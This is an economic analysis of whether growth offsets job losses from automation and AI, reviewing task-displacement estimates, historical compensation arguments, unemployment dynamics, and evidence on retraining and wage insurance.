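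De Nardis and Parente (2021), in *Technology, Task and wage-bill changes in the EU countries*, applied a similar method to France, Germany, Italy and Spain for 1970–2017. In these countries too, the wage bill grew more slowly mainly because productivity growth slowed. Displacement also accelerated, but less than in the United States, and reinstatement picked up somewhat, though not enough to offset the displacement.

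Like the employment identity, these breakdowns cannot show whether automation raised or lowered the demand for labour on balance, because they do not separate automation's contribution to output from other sources of growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) measured tasks differently and reached a more favorable result. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016, US workers lost an average of 19% of their tasks to automation and gained 22% through new ones. The estimate of new tasks is probably rough, because it counts new job titles and assumes that each represents the same amount of new work. Workers without a college degree lost between 20 and 30% of their tasks, while the new tasks went disproportionately to better-educated workers. These data end in 2016 and the earlier data in 2017, so they reflect the effects of robots and office software, and projecting the same rates onto generative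 AI would be risky.

### Automation or employer power?

Acemoglu and Restrepo used changes in labour shares to infer that machines had taken over tasks, but labour shares can fall for other reasons. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning US think tank, made a broader version of this objection in 2024. It argued that economists who assume competitive labour markets tend to attribute any large change in wages or employment to technology, because their assumption leaves little room for other causes. In its view, wage growth has been weak since 1979 mainly because power shifted to employers as unions declined, Congress let the minimum wage stagnate for long periods, and policymakers tolerated high unemployment.

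The 2019 estimates can count the effects of growing employer power as displacement, which is a serious problem. For example, an industry might produce $100 million worth of output and pay $60 million in wages. If its workers come to have fewer other employers to choose from, firms can pay them less than their work is worth, and the wage bill might drop to $54 million. The 2019 method would attribute most of that fall to displacement, even though nobody had installed a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that growing employer power could distort their results, as could firms' growing ability to charge customers more than their costs. Weaker unions would not necessarily distort them, as long as firms kept hiring until an extra worker was worth no more than the wage.

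The link between automation and lost tasks remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for trade and offshoring. An industry's exposure to imports of finished goods from China was unrelated to its estimated loss of tasks. Offshoring was related to it, which makes sense because moving a task abroad takes it away from domestic workers, much as automating it would.

They also checked their estimates against seven more direct measures, including the use of robots, the share of routine jobs and the number of new job titles. All seven were related to the estimates in the expected way, but each accounted for only 8 to 18% of the differences between industries, so much of the variation may have other explanations.

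Acemoglu and colleagues gave a better reply in their 2025 work. They counted a fall in an industry's labour share as automation only to the extent that they could predict it from the industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and software, whereas the earlier method counted every unexplained fall. These three technologies accounted for about half of the differences in labour-share changes between industries. In parts of the transport sector, for example, the labour share fell a lot with little sign of automation, so most of that fall no longer counted. Automation still accounted for half of the differences in wage growth between the 500 groups of workers, even after allowing for each industry's productivity growth and changes in markups (the gap between prices and costs), which accounted for only 8%.

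That is good evidence that automation displaced workers and that the pattern is not just a by-product of measuring labour shares. It is weaker evidence about the role of employer power, since markups reflect a firm's power over its customers, not its staff. Acemoglu and colleagues think uncompetitive labour markets may explain some of what their model cannot.

The Economic Policy Institute also argues that productivity has grown slowly in recent decades, when one would expect fast growth if machines were replacing people faster than before. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that so-so automation can displace many workers while adding little to productivity. This could well be true, but it makes their account harder to test, because faster automation would then be consistent with either fast or slow productivity growth.

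Restrepo, who has a stake in the question, surveyed the research and concludes that it offers wide "qualitative" support for displacement. That seems fair, but the yearly rates deserve less confidence. Employer power may have made the 0.70% figure too high, but the method understates both displacement and reinstatement when an industry automates some tasks and creates others within the same five-year period.

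What growth can do about a falling labour share depends on why the share is falling. When machines have taken over tasks, growth has to create new work or expand the work that people still do. When employers are paying less for the same work, low unemployment can help because workers can get better offers elsewhere. The Economic Policy Institute cites the late 1990s, when most American workers had healthy wage growth even as the internet spread through the economy.

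## How does growth create new work, and when does it fail to?

When a firm replaces workers with a machine, it uses part of the saved wages to pay for the machine. It can pass the rest on to customers by cutting prices, keep it as profit, or share it with the remaining staff. Optimists argue that whoever gets the money will spend or invest it, and that other employers will need people to meet the new demand.

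Economists were already making this argument in the early nineteenth century. Karl Marx, who rejected it, called it the theory of compensation, and economists still call each route from a labour-saving technology to new jobs a compensation mechanism. *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries* (Vivarelli, 2011) describes six: lower prices, new investment, higher incomes, lower wages, jobs making the machines, and new products. The task model includes several of these under other names. *Innovation and the labor market* (Corrocher, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) points out that the productivity effect is the old argument about lower prices and that the reinstatement effect resembles the one about new products.

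### Lower prices

Suppose 1,000 workers, each paid $1,000 a week, sew 100,000 shirts a week. If labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price down to cost, a shirt sells for $10. A cheap new attachment for the sewing machines then lets each worker sew 125 shirts instead of 100, and the price falls by 20% to $8. The effect on jobs depends on how many more shirts people buy.

| | Before | Sales grow by 40% | Sales grow by 10% |
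|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a shirt | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Shirts sold per week | 100,000 | 140,000 | 110,000 |
| Shirts per worker | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Workers needed | 1,000 | 1,120 | 880 |
| Customers' weekly spending on shirts | $1,000,000 | $1,120,000 | $880,000 |

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. It is about 2 in the middle column and 0.5 in the last. For small price changes, the industry gains jobs if the elasticity is above one and loses them if it is below. (For a price cut as large as 20%, sales have to grow by 25% to keep all 1,000 workers.)

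Elasticity affects where people work more than how many work. When sales grow by only 10%, customers have $120,000 a week left over, enough to pay the 120 redundant shirtmakers to do something else. When sales grow by 40%, customers take the extra $120,000 from their other spending, so other industries may shrink. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 million workers, 5 million jobs disappeared because spending and prices both stayed the same. If prices fall as fast as the labour needed for each product, the same spending buys the larger output and total employment need not fall.

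John Stuart Mill saw a weakness in this argument, which Vivarelli quotes. The 120 redundant shirtmakers have lost $120,000 a week in wages, so they buy less. At first, this cancels out the extra spending by shirt customers, and no employer has a reason to hire the shirtmakers until total spending recovers. Optimists have often assumed that it will, relying on Say's law, the doctrine that supply creates its own demand.

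Lower prices also require competition. A firm without serious rivals could leave the price at $10, sell the same 100,000 shirts with 800 workers, and keep the $200,000 a week it saves.

The elasticity rule is less favourable to the shirtmakers if labour is only part of the cost. If labour is half the cost, machines have to cut the labour in each shirt by 40% to lower the price by 20%. If sales then grew by 40%, the factory would have 16% fewer workers, although the people who make the cloth would have 40% more work.

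### Why an industry can gain jobs and later lose them

American cotton mills, steelworks and car factories added workers for decades while their productivity rose fast. Later, productivity kept rising but employment fell. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains both phases by a fall in the elasticity of demand, which he estimates roughly.

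| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the early nineteenth century, the average adult had one set of clothes. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full wardrobes and didn't buy much more when prices fell further. Bessen shows mathematically that this pattern is common. If people have many possible uses for a product and value them differently, demand is elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones under several standard distributions of those values.

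In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen uses this history to dispute the idea that so-so technologies are the main danger to employment. Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates whether employment was rising or falling. He argues that demand determines whether an industry gains or loses jobs, while the speed of technical change affects how quickly this happens.

I would be wrong to treat the estimates as precise, and Bessen does not.

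Incomes rose about thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in cloth purchases came from lower prices and how much from higher incomes. Population growth also added customers early on, and imports displaced some jobs later. His equations fit the consumption data almost perfectly, but many curves would fit a series that climbs steeply and then levels off. The broad pattern is still convincing, because price cuts plainly increased purchases of cloth, steel and cars far more when these goods were new and expensive than similar cuts would today.

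Demand for many services that AI could make cheaper, such as health care and financial advice, may still be elastic. Bessen's example is software that searches legal documents, which spread while the number of paralegals grew. But if AI cuts prices quickly, an industry could move from gaining jobs to losing them in years instead of decades.

Higher demand helps workers only if they still do part of the job. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen finds that only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the late 2010s, he expected AI to automate most occupations only partially over the next ten or twenty years, but he was judging by much weaker systems than today's.

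### Profits, investment and Ricardo's change of mind

If a firm keeps its savings as profit, the owners can invest the money in new businesses that hire people. The early nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo at first thought this would protect workers. He reasoned that if machines quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the owners of the capital that had employed them would use it to employ people elsewhere.

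In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now argued that machines are "often very injurious" to workers. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes the change to the collapse in handloom weavers' wages, which Ricardo had seen for himself. The chapter does not mention the weavers, though, and relies on a numerical example.

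A capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. Each year his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, so he can pay the same wages again and keep £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after taking his usual £2,000 he has only £5,500 left for wages, enough to employ fewer than half as many people. Using the machine, they produce £7,500 worth of goods a year, which replaces the £5,500 and pays him £2,000 again, so he has no reason to return to employing the original number of workers.

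Ricardo's machinery example supports sceptics of growth less than its fame suggests. The workers lose their jobs because total production halves rather than grows, and Ricardo says that every class benefits if production does not fall. He also assumes a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings. He opposes discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home.

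Ricardo came closer to describing growth without jobs in an example about horses. A farmer with 100 workers may find it profitable to give the food of 50 of them to horses. The farm may then produce more than before, but some workers become redundant unless it produces enough to support all of them and the horses. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior accepted only two cases in which machinery could lower the general level of wages. In the first, people who would otherwise have produced goods for workers build machines instead. In the second, the machine consumes more of those goods than it produces.

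One modern objection to the investment mechanism is that owners may delay investing if they are pessimistic about future sales. Another is that they may invest in something that needs few workers, such as an automated warehouse. Vivarelli concludes that investment can then only partly make up for the lost jobs.

### Making the machines

Early defenders of compensation counted the work of building machines as a replacement for the jobs lost. Marx, in *Capital*, answered with the example of a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 workers at £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery. That £1,500 has to cover materials and the machine maker's profit as well as wages, so it employs fewer than 50 mechanics. Their work also ends once the machinery is built, while the carpet makers would have been needed every year. The mechanics stay employed only if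 other manufacturers keep replacing workers with machines.

Few economists now defend this mechanism. Vivarelli adds that firms usually buy new machines to replace old ones, which may create no extra work for machine makers. Corrocher and colleagues note that robots now help build robots.

Marx also used the carpet factory to argue that machinery frees no money to rehire the dismissed workers, since the £1,500 is tied up in the machine. His arithmetic is misleading, because a machine that lasts ten years costs about £150 a year and replaces £1,500 a year in wages. That leaves £1,350 a year for lower prices, new investment or the owner's spending.

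Marx's better objection concerns who gets the new jobs. He accepted that machinery could raise employment in other industries. For example, power looms that produce four times as much cloth need four times as much yarn. But he argued that young people entering the labour market would fill many of the vacancies, while the dismissed workers, trained for one narrow task, would end up in overcrowded and badly paid trades. This could happen even if total employment recovered completely.

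The new jobs may not last. Cheap machine-made yarn at first gave handloom weavers more work and higher earnings, which drew people into the trade. By Marx's count, the trade grew to 800,000 cotton weavers before the power loom took over their work too.

### Higher pay or lower pay

Two of the six mechanisms work through wages. If the remaining workers win a share of the savings as higher pay, they spend more, which creates jobs for others. Employers may also hire more of the displaced workers if those workers accept lower pay. Both mechanisms are unlikely to be strong in the same labour market, because people competing for scarce jobs can't easily demand a raise.

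Vivarelli thinks higher pay worked well as a source of new jobs in the 1950s and 1960s, when unions secured a large share of productivity gains and workers spent the money on mass-produced goods. He argues that this effect has weakened since then because workers have less power over how firms distribute those gains. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, also think wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share.

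Lower pay has limits as a remedy. In the earlier example, a camera that cost 45 cents a shirt replaced a person who inspected 60 shirts an hour. To win the task back, that person would have to work for less than $27 an hour, or less than $12 if the camera's cost fell to 20 cents a shirt. Lower wages can still make other work worth paying for, but they also reduce what workers spend. A firm that has built its production process around machines may not go back to using people just because wages have dipped.

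### New products and new kinds of work

Marx conceded that new products create jobs, though he thought they created few. From the 1861 census of England and Wales, he counted 94,145 people working in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways, compared with 1.2 million servants. These five industries employed about 1% of the roughly eight million people he considered economically active.

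Over a longer period, new work has been far more important. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index of about 30,000 occupational titles that US census staff use to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Apollo's *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024) cites this study for the 60% figure mentioned earlier. That figure is the share of today's workers whose occupations did not exist in 1940, though people often misquote it as the share of today's occupations.

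The figure does not show that new work replaced 60% of the old jobs. American employment roughly tripled between 1940 and 2018, so even if every old specialty had kept its 1940 headcount, about two-thirds of the 2018 workforce would have been doing something else. Many new titles also describe a specialised version of an existing job, such as solar electrician.

To study where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if its text resembled descriptions of the tasks workers perform, as augmentation if it resembled descriptions of what an occupation produces, or as both. For example, a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counted as automation for mail handlers, while one for a method of strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for beauty workers.

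New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, but automation did not predict them. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. To check that patents were not simply following employment, the researchers used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the results held. This is good evidence against the idea that automation reliably creates jobs to replace the ones it eliminates.

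It is also some of the best evidence that growth creates new kinds of work. New job titles appeared faster in occupations where changes in the population's age structure raised demand, and more slowly where competition from Chinese imports reduced it, even among occupations with similar exposure to augmentation.

Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Automation also seems to have reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not become more helpful. Autor and colleagues caution that their patent measures are too imprecise to settle this last point.

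Some new products create more work than others. Vivarelli says the car created far more jobs than the home computer. Corrocher and colleagues add that a new product may take sales from an old one, or be a labour-saving machine for the firm that buys it. AI could both create new services in education and health care and automate existing ones.

### Do gains elsewhere make up for the losses?

Autor and Salomons found that job gains elsewhere made up for the losses in industries that became more productive. In their data for 1970–2007, these gains came from industries that buy from the more productive ones and from higher total spending. If steel becomes cheaper, for example, carmakers can sell more cars and hire more people.

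Over the period studied, growth replaced the jobs lost to automation but did not restore workers' share of income. An earlier version of the study, *Is automation labor-displacing?* (2018), reports that productivity growth did not reduce this share in the 1970s but increasingly did so afterwards, largely because wages responded less.

Research on industrial robots is less encouraging. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas where most residents also work, by how exposed their industries were to robots. According to the summary in *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022), the share of people with jobs fell in more exposed zones relative to others, with the largest losses in routine manual and blue-collar work.

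A local comparison of this kind cannot by itself show what happened to national employment. Suppose robots eliminate 1,000 jobs in one region, while cheaper goods create 600 jobs there and 600 in a region without robots. The first region loses 400 jobs and the second gains 600, a difference of 1,000, but the country gains 200 jobs overall. The comparison is still good evidence of local harm, which matters a great deal to people who cannot easily move.

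Studies of individual firms can overstate how many jobs automation adds across the economy. Bessen cites research in which firms that adopted robots increased employment, but some of those firms may have taken customers from rivals that then cut jobs. He also cites two studies, one of them on Germany, that found no effect of robots on employment.

Hötte and colleagues screened 8,748 publications from 1988 to April 2021 and kept 127 empirical studies that covered at least one developed country. Of the 103 that examined whether technology replaced labour, 67% found that it did. Of the 79 that examined whether it created jobs directly linked to the technology, including jobs at suppliers, 81% found that it did. Of the 33 that looked for job gains through lower prices or higher incomes, 70% found support. Hötte and colleagues conclude that job creation has typically more than offset replacement.

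That conclusion is stronger than a count of studies can support, because ten studies that find small gains do not outweigh one that finds a large loss. Hötte and colleagues also used a lenient standard for job creation. A rise in demand for one group of workers was enough, and evidence of higher productivity alone could count as support for the income effect.

The studies that estimated the net effect on employment are more informative. About 29% found a gain, 18% found a loss, 35% found that the effect depended on factors such as the technology or the type of worker, and 18% were inconclusive. These results are hard to reconcile with a general pattern of mass job destruction, but they are also far from showing that new jobs automatically make up for lost ones. Low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers often lost out even where total employment held up.

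## Does the speed of displacement matter?

Even if the economy eventually creates as many jobs as machines eliminate, the new jobs may come too late for the people who lost the old ones. The harm depends partly on how quickly the old jobs disappear.

Suppose an occupation employs 400,000 people, with 10,000 of every age from 25 to 64, and machines will eventually do half of the work. If the change takes forty years, employers need 5,000 fewer people each year, while 10,000 retire. They can still hire 5,000 people a year without laying anyone off. Other young people who might have entered the occupation can study something else, or move to a city with better prospects, before they have built a career.

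If the change takes five years, employers need 40,000 fewer people each year. At most 50,000 retire in that time, so employers have to dismiss at least 150,000, even if they hire nobody. Many of these people will have a mortgage, children at a local school and skills that few other employers want.

### Losing jobs and finding them

Unemployment depends on how fast people lose jobs and how fast they find them. Let d be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a year, and a the share of unemployed people who find one. If nobody enters or leaves the labour force, unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal:

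d × employed = a × unemployed

which gives

unemployment rate = d / (d + a)

If 2% of employed people lose their jobs each year (d) and 38% of unemployed people find work (a), the unemployment rate settles at 5%. In a labour force of 100 million, 1.9 million of the 95 million employed people lose their jobs each year, and 1.9 million of the 5 million unemployed find work. If d doubles to 4%, unemployment rises to 9.5%, and a would have to double to 76% to bring it back to 5%.

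A wave of automation may raise d only temporarily. The table compares different ways of displacing an extra 10% of workers, starting from 5% unemployment. After each wave, d returns to 2% and a to 38%.

| | Over 40 years | Over 5 years | Over 5 years, while jobs are harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people losing jobs each year (d) | 2.25% | 4% | 4% |
| Unemployed people finding jobs each year (a) | 38% | 38% | 19% |
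| Highest unemployment rate | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| Extra years of unemployment per 100 people in the labour force | 24 | 23 | 45 |

The first two columns have almost the same total unemployment, because displaced workers in both take about 2.6 years on average to find a job. Faster displacement concentrates the unemployment in fewer years. It adds to the total only if it also makes jobs harder to find, as in the last column.

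People in the United States normally find work much faster than in this example. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2025) use a pre-pandemic job-finding rate of 28% a month, so an average search lasts about three months. To match 5% unemployment, they assume that jobs end at a rate of about 21% a year. At these rates, adding two percentage points to d would raise unemployment only to about 5.4%. This is a strong point for the optimists if workers displaced by machines find jobs as quickly as other unemployed people do.

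### Which of these numbers can growth change?

Growth mainly raises *a*, since firms advertise more vacancies when customers buy more. It also lowers *d* by keeping struggling firms in business, but *d* may rise if the growth comes from automation.

If displacement is spread over a decade, hiring could need to rise only modestly to reabsorb the displaced workers. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market*, the economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace 6–7% of workers over about ten years, or roughly a million people a year. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market* puts normal turnover at about 30 million jobs created and 29 million lost each year, so creating jobs 5% faster would be more than enough to reabsorb them. If the same displacement took two years, job creation would have to speed up by about 18%.

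More vacancies reduce unemployment only if unemployed people can fill them. If a town has 1,000 redundant bookkeepers and the nearest hospital is short of 1,000 nurses, extra spending on health care will mostly push up nurses' pay until some of the bookkeepers have trained as nurses. When unemployment is high and employers still cannot fill their vacancies, the main obstacle to hiring is probably skills and matching. When there are too few vacancies of any kind, it is more likely to be a lack of spending. Fast displacement makes a shortage of skills more likely, because many people with the same outdated skills start looking for work at once.

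Retraining is also limited by the number of teachers and course places. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain and re-employ at most 2.6% of its workforce a year. In the model, machines eventually displace 31.5% of workers whether adoption is slow or fast. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, 8% of the displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% if it takes 4.4 years. In a workforce of 100 million, that is about 2.5 million people with slow adoption and 8.2 million with fast adoption.

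Workers leave because a longer queue makes waiting less worthwhile relative to retiring or claiming disability benefits. Each person who joins the queue also slows down everyone else. At the peak of the slow transition, displacing one more worker costs the others about 1.3 years of average earnings, which the firm installing the machine has no reason to consider.

Levy Yeyati chose the 8% as an input to match US survey data, and the 26% depends on an assumed limit on retraining. With half the retraining capacity, the shares would be 24% and 45%. The model also leaves out any direct increase in labour demand that automation causes in other industries, so it may exaggerate how many people give up. It still illustrates well why growth can fail to raise employment when training is the bottleneck.

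Displacement can be sudden even when technical progress is slow. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), unemployment may rise gradually at first and then jump when a further improvement in AI allows firms run entirely by machines to drive out firms that employ only people.

### A model in which growth brings displacement with it

Wang and Wong's own model, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, is mostly about d. It is a search model, meaning that firms and unemployed people need time to find each other. AI learns from people at work, so it improves faster when more of them have jobs, but it also deteriorates through errors:

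growth of AI capability = μ × employment rate − δ

where μ is the rate at which AI learns and δ the rate at which it deteriorates.

Better AI makes workers more productive, but it also gives firms more frequent opportunities to replace them. When one comes up, the firm and the worker renegotiate the wage. If keeping the job is worth more to the two of them together than the AI is worth to the firm, they can agree on lower pay and the worker stays. Otherwise no wage satisfies both, and the firm replaces the worker.

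In the long run, this economy can settle into one of three steady states:

- **No AI:** AI deteriorates faster than it learns and eventually disappears.
- **Some AI:** firms replace workers until so few remain that AI learns only just fast enough to make up for its errors. Its capability then stops growing.
- **Unbounded AI:** AI keeps improving, but firms keep their workers because rising productivity makes each job too valuable to end. Employment is about the same as it would be without AI, or slightly higher.

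Using US figures, Wang and Wong find that only the some-AI state is possible. Output per worker rises by 366%, which they summarise as a threefold gain, while employment falls by 23%, from 95% of the labour force to 73%. About half of this loss, 11.5 percentage points, comes in the first five years. The remaining workers produce about 3.6 times as much as the whole workforce did before, so growth does not restore employment in this case.

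In this steady state, unemployed people find jobs about 43% faster than before, but workers lose them about ten times as fast. Faster hiring would not raise employment in the long run, because employment always settles at δ/μ. If more people found work, AI would learn more from them and replace them sooner.

The 23% employment loss therefore depends entirely on two numbers that nobody has measured well. For δ, Wang and Wong assume that AI loses half its capability in 18 months. They borrow this figure from Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a regular pace. The employment loss falls to 18.5% if they assume 17 months instead, and rises to 27.1% with 19 months.

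The basis for μ is weaker still. Wang and Wong use a typical machine-learning "learning rate" of 0.001. This rate controls how much each step of training adjusts a model, and has little to do with how quickly AI learns someone's job. They give a range of 0.0001 to 0.01. Their formula would leave only about 7% of the labour force employed at the top of that range, and AI would disappear at the bottom.

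Wang and Wong's figures also imply that the average job would eventually last about six months, compared with nearly five years before AI. From the start, AI would replace workers about twice as fast as jobs normally end, which is hard to reconcile with US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026. Wang and Wong defend the five-year loss by citing layoffs of 5 to 15% at companies such as Meta and Intel, but cuts at a few technology firms are poor evidence about a whole economy.

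The model shows how one technology could raise both output and d, although the 23% is not a useful forecast. More importantly, when Wang and Wong let productivity grow without any displacement, as a stand-in for the spread of computers, unemployment fell by only 0.16 percentage points. In their model, pay, unemployment benefits and the cost of hiring all rise with productivity, so growth gives firms little extra reason to hire.

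### What happens to people who lose their jobs?

Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that by January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Among those aged 25 to 54, 72.9% were working, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Although some had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, these figures suggest that displaced workers take much longer to find work than the three-month average search.

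Many also earn less. Of those who moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier.

These figures cover every cause of job loss. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research on technology in particular. The Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 Americans over several decades and identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most. In the ten years after workers lost jobs in these occupations, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

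They also took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, and often had to accept more routine work because technology had made their old skills less valuable. In recessions, the gap grew by about three weeks of unemployment and five percentage points in the risk of leaving the labour force. So growth helps displaced workers but does not fully protect them.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others, mainly because they changed occupations more easily. AI may not follow this pattern, since Barr is concerned that early-career workers are already feeling its effects.

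Many of the people most exposed to AI seem able to adapt. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million of them in occupations where people are comparatively well equipped to change jobs. It finds that another 6.1 million, 4.2% of the workforce, are exposed and poorly equipped. But the study rates workers by their own characteristics, and even a well-equipped accountant may struggle if thousands of others are applying for the same vacancies.

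### How can temporary unemployment become permanent?

People who are out of work for a long time lose skills and contacts, and some stop looking. Employers may also become wary of them. Levy Yeyati cites research on Americans who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks in 2007–2011 and were eligible for unemployment benefits. In an average month, 7.8% of them found a job and 9.3% left the labour force.

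That is far below the 28% of all unemployed people who found a job in an average month of 2019. The deep recession explains part of the difference, as does the tendency of the easiest people to hire to find work first. Long unemployment itself probably explains some of the rest.

Economists call this kind of lasting damage hysteresis. In the earlier example, suppose a wave of displacement ends and d returns to 2%, but a recovers only to 30% because many of the unemployed have lost skills. Unemployment then settles at 6.3% instead of 5%, even though machines are displacing people no faster than before the wave. If discouraged workers leave the labour force instead, the damage may not show up in the unemployment rate.

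This damage is partly reversible, as the long US recovery of the 2010s suggests. But a worker who retires at 58 may never come back, so a recovery within a year helps more than an equally strong one five years later. Keeping people in the labour force until the recovery may also help. In the research Levy Yeyati cites, ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits reduced the share leaving the labour force each month by about half a percentage point.

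### Do retraining and wage insurance work?

Retraining could help if a lack of skills is the constraint, but large public programmes have a disappointing record. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) examined 23 million periods of participation in the main US programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Only about 5% of participants received any training; most got lighter help, such as job-search assistance. Afterwards, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. They add that earlier randomised trials of government programmes found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings.

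Apprenticeships had the best results, though people who get apprenticeships might have done well without them. The study measured exposure to older kinds of automation, so it is not direct evidence about AI.

Two other studies are more encouraging. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which training for jobs in particular industries raised low-wage workers' earnings by 12 to 34%. However, these programmes screened applicants and worked by getting people into better-paid industries, which may not have room for everyone. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares trainees with similar people who received only help with job searches. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024.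 This was not a randomised trial, so some of the gain may reflect who chose to train.

Wage insurance encourages people to accept a lower-paid job sooner by replacing part of the pay they lose. A US scheme for workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade covered up to half of the lost pay for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could receive up to $5,000 a year.

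In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people just above and just below 50, the minimum age to qualify for wage insurance. They adjusted for other benefits that become easier to get at 50 by making the same comparison among workers whose employers' applications to the scheme had failed. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect had disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26%) more, excluding the insurance payments. The government recovered the cost through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

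This is good evidence that wage insurance can help older workers return to work sooner, which reduces the risk of lasting damage. It did not make them more likely to change industry or move house, so it may help less when people's occupations are disappearing. Results elsewhere have been weaker. A randomised trial in Canada found modest effects, partly because participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and few people used a similar scheme in Germany.

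Retraining and wage insurance could also work less well on a large scale. When vacancies are limited, helping one applicant get a job may mean that another does not. Levy Yeyati cites research in which help for some job seekers reduced the chances of others. These programmes are therefore likely to work best when growth is also creating vacancies.

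## Did growth restore employment after earlier waves of automation?

Fears that machines would eliminate jobs have spread in rich countries several times since the Second World War. The United States in the 1960s, western Europe after 1973 and the United States after 1991 offer some evidence on whether growth restores lost jobs. None of these cases isolates the effect of growth, because wars, oil shocks and policy changes also affected employment.

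### The American automation debate

When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3% of the American labour force was unemployed. The rate rose in each of the next recessions and never fell all the way back. In late 1963, after more than two years of growth, it was still 5.6%. Computers and automatic machine tools were spreading through factories in the same years, and many people linked them to the higher unemployment.

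In March 1964 a group of activists, writers and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). They argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour, and noted that a machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. They expected few new private-sector jobs in the coming years and asked the government to guarantee everybody an income. They also wanted large public works, but thought it would be "deceptive" to promise that these would produce full employment.

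Their most striking figure was that private industry "through its own efforts" had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. A similar count for 1957 to 1963, in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, suggests how the number could be so small. It attributes 46% of the new jobs to government employment, 19% to government purchases, 16% to non-profit institutions and 14% to part-time work. That leaves about 5%, or 215,000. This method excludes the jobs of an engineer building military aircraft for a private company and a part-time shop assistant. The count is decent evidence that government spending was supporting employment, but it doesn't show that firms had stopped needing workers.

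Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, argued that new technology and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labour away from poorly educated workers and towards highly educated ones, and that workers were adapting too slowly. He did not think work was running out, and he accepted that weak spending also contributed to unemployment. But he expected a large stimulus to cause shortages of skilled labour, and therefore inflation, before unemployment fell to 4%.

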